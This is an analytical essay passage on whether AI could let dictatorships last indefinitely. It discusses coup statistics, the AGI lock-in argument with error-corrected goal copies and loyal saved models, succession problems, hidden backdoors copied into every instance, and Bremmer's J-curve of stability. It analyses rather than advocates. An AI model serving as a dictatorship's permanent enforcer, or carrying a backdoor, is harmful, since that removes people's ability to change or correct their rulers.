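History only partly supports Caplan's account. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, with little relaxation of control. Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping proved more open to reform than Stalin and Mao, but Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how they came to lead the Soviet Union and China. His book on their rise is titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. If personal standing and control of armed men decide who succeeds a leader, reformers need not win, and AI that commanded the security forces could settle the outcome.

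Dictators also face threats from inside their own regimes. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed only 32. AI that exposed plots or carried out orders without human help would protect a dictator against the most common of these threats. But another dictator often replaces the one removed, so protecting a leader isn't the same as preserving a regime.

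The fullest argument that AI could make a regime permanent is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that people could digitally store a detailed description of an institution's goals without loss, and build AI systems that competently pursued those goals. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

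The argument that AI could preserve an institution's goals relies on error correction. Suppose each stored copy of a goal has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and repairs any that differs from the majority, it loses the goal only if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.03% a year, or about 0.001% with five copies, where at least three would have to fail. Human institutions can also copy a constitution exactly, but each generation of judges reads it differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could also preserve its interpreters, by saving a perfectly loyal model and regularly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

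### What could still break it

**Foreign rivals.** A locked-in dictatorship in one country could still lose a war or fall behind economically. But AI would ease Caplan's dilemma, since a regime could learn from foreign science without sending its future leaders abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that autocracies could build automated industry faster than democracies, because they can force people to save more and ignore environmental rules. Nuclear weapons already make it very dangerous to invade some dictatorships. So foreign competition may not remove an AI-equipped dictator, but as long as it exists, nobody can be sure that his regime is permanent.

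Global lock-in would require someone to overcome or absorb every serious rival. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats a permanent global dictatorship as potentially as bad as extinction. An overview of the same problem, *Stable totalitarianism*, ranks it somewhat below the most pressing problems because such a dictatorship would take several unlikely steps, beginning with dominance over a large part of the world.

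**Splits at the top.** A ruler with a loyal AI must decide whom it will obey after he dies. If he names an heir, the heir gains a reason to hurry his death, which political scientists call the crown prince problem. If he names nobody, his ministers and engineers may fight over the access codes. He could order the AI to keep enforcing his wishes after his death, but his colleagues would then face permanent rule by instructions they couldn't change, and would have good reason to prevent this while he still needed them.

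**Errors in the AI.** Extra copies of an AI protect its goal only against faults that don't affect every copy. If the original model's goal differed from what its founder intended, every copy would have the same error, and a hidden backdoor would be in all of them too. A saved model would also become outdated, because it would contain no information about weapons or ideas that appeared later. The regime would have to update it, and each update would give someone a chance to change its loyalties or introduce a mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think careful testing by other AI systems could manage this, but nobody has tried it for even a decade. AI could also strengthen autocrats' long-standing tendency to believe their own propaganda.

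AI could therefore plausibly help a dictatorship outlive its founder and survive for several generations. The claim that it could last millions of years is much more speculative, since that would require reliable AI and no strong rivals.

### Bremmer's J-curve

The political scientist Ian Bremmer combines early disorder with later control in a different way. About twenty years ago he drew a curve of a country's stability against its openness. Very closed countries are fairly stable, partly open ones are the least stable, and mature democracies are the most stable, so the curve looks like a J.

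In Nepali Times, Bremmer argues that AI will change the shape of this curve twice. He expects that as AI spreads, very closed and very open societies will both become more fragile, flattening the J into a shallow U. Later, as the technology improves and a few governments and companies control the most advanced models, he expects autocracies to become more stable and democracies less so. The curve would then be a reversed J, with closed countries the most stable.

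Some evidence supports the original curve. Knutsen and Nygård (2015) found that semi-democracies survive for less time than either autocracies or democracies. Research on civil war once seemed to support it too, because countries between democracy and autocracy had the most civil wars. But James Vreeland showed in 2008 that the usual measure of democracy counted some political violence as a sign of being in between, and the pattern largely disappeared when he removed that part of the measure.

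Bremmer offers no data for either bend. The finding that facial recognition reduced local unrest in China is consistent with closed systems gaining, but it comes from one country. Less evidence supports the claim that very closed countries will become more fragile first, since China began regulating chatbots within months of their appearance. Bremmer also cites Hungary and Turkey as places where politics has become more closed, but their leaders relied mainly on emergency decrees, loyal judges and friendly media owners, none of which required AI.

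Bremmer's forecast also depends on control of the best models becoming concentrated, but open-weight models are still only months behind. He sees decentralised open models as the main way to avoid his gloomier outcome, and points to engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building one on DeepSeek. But authorities can use open models too, as Chinese prison officials do with DeepSeek.
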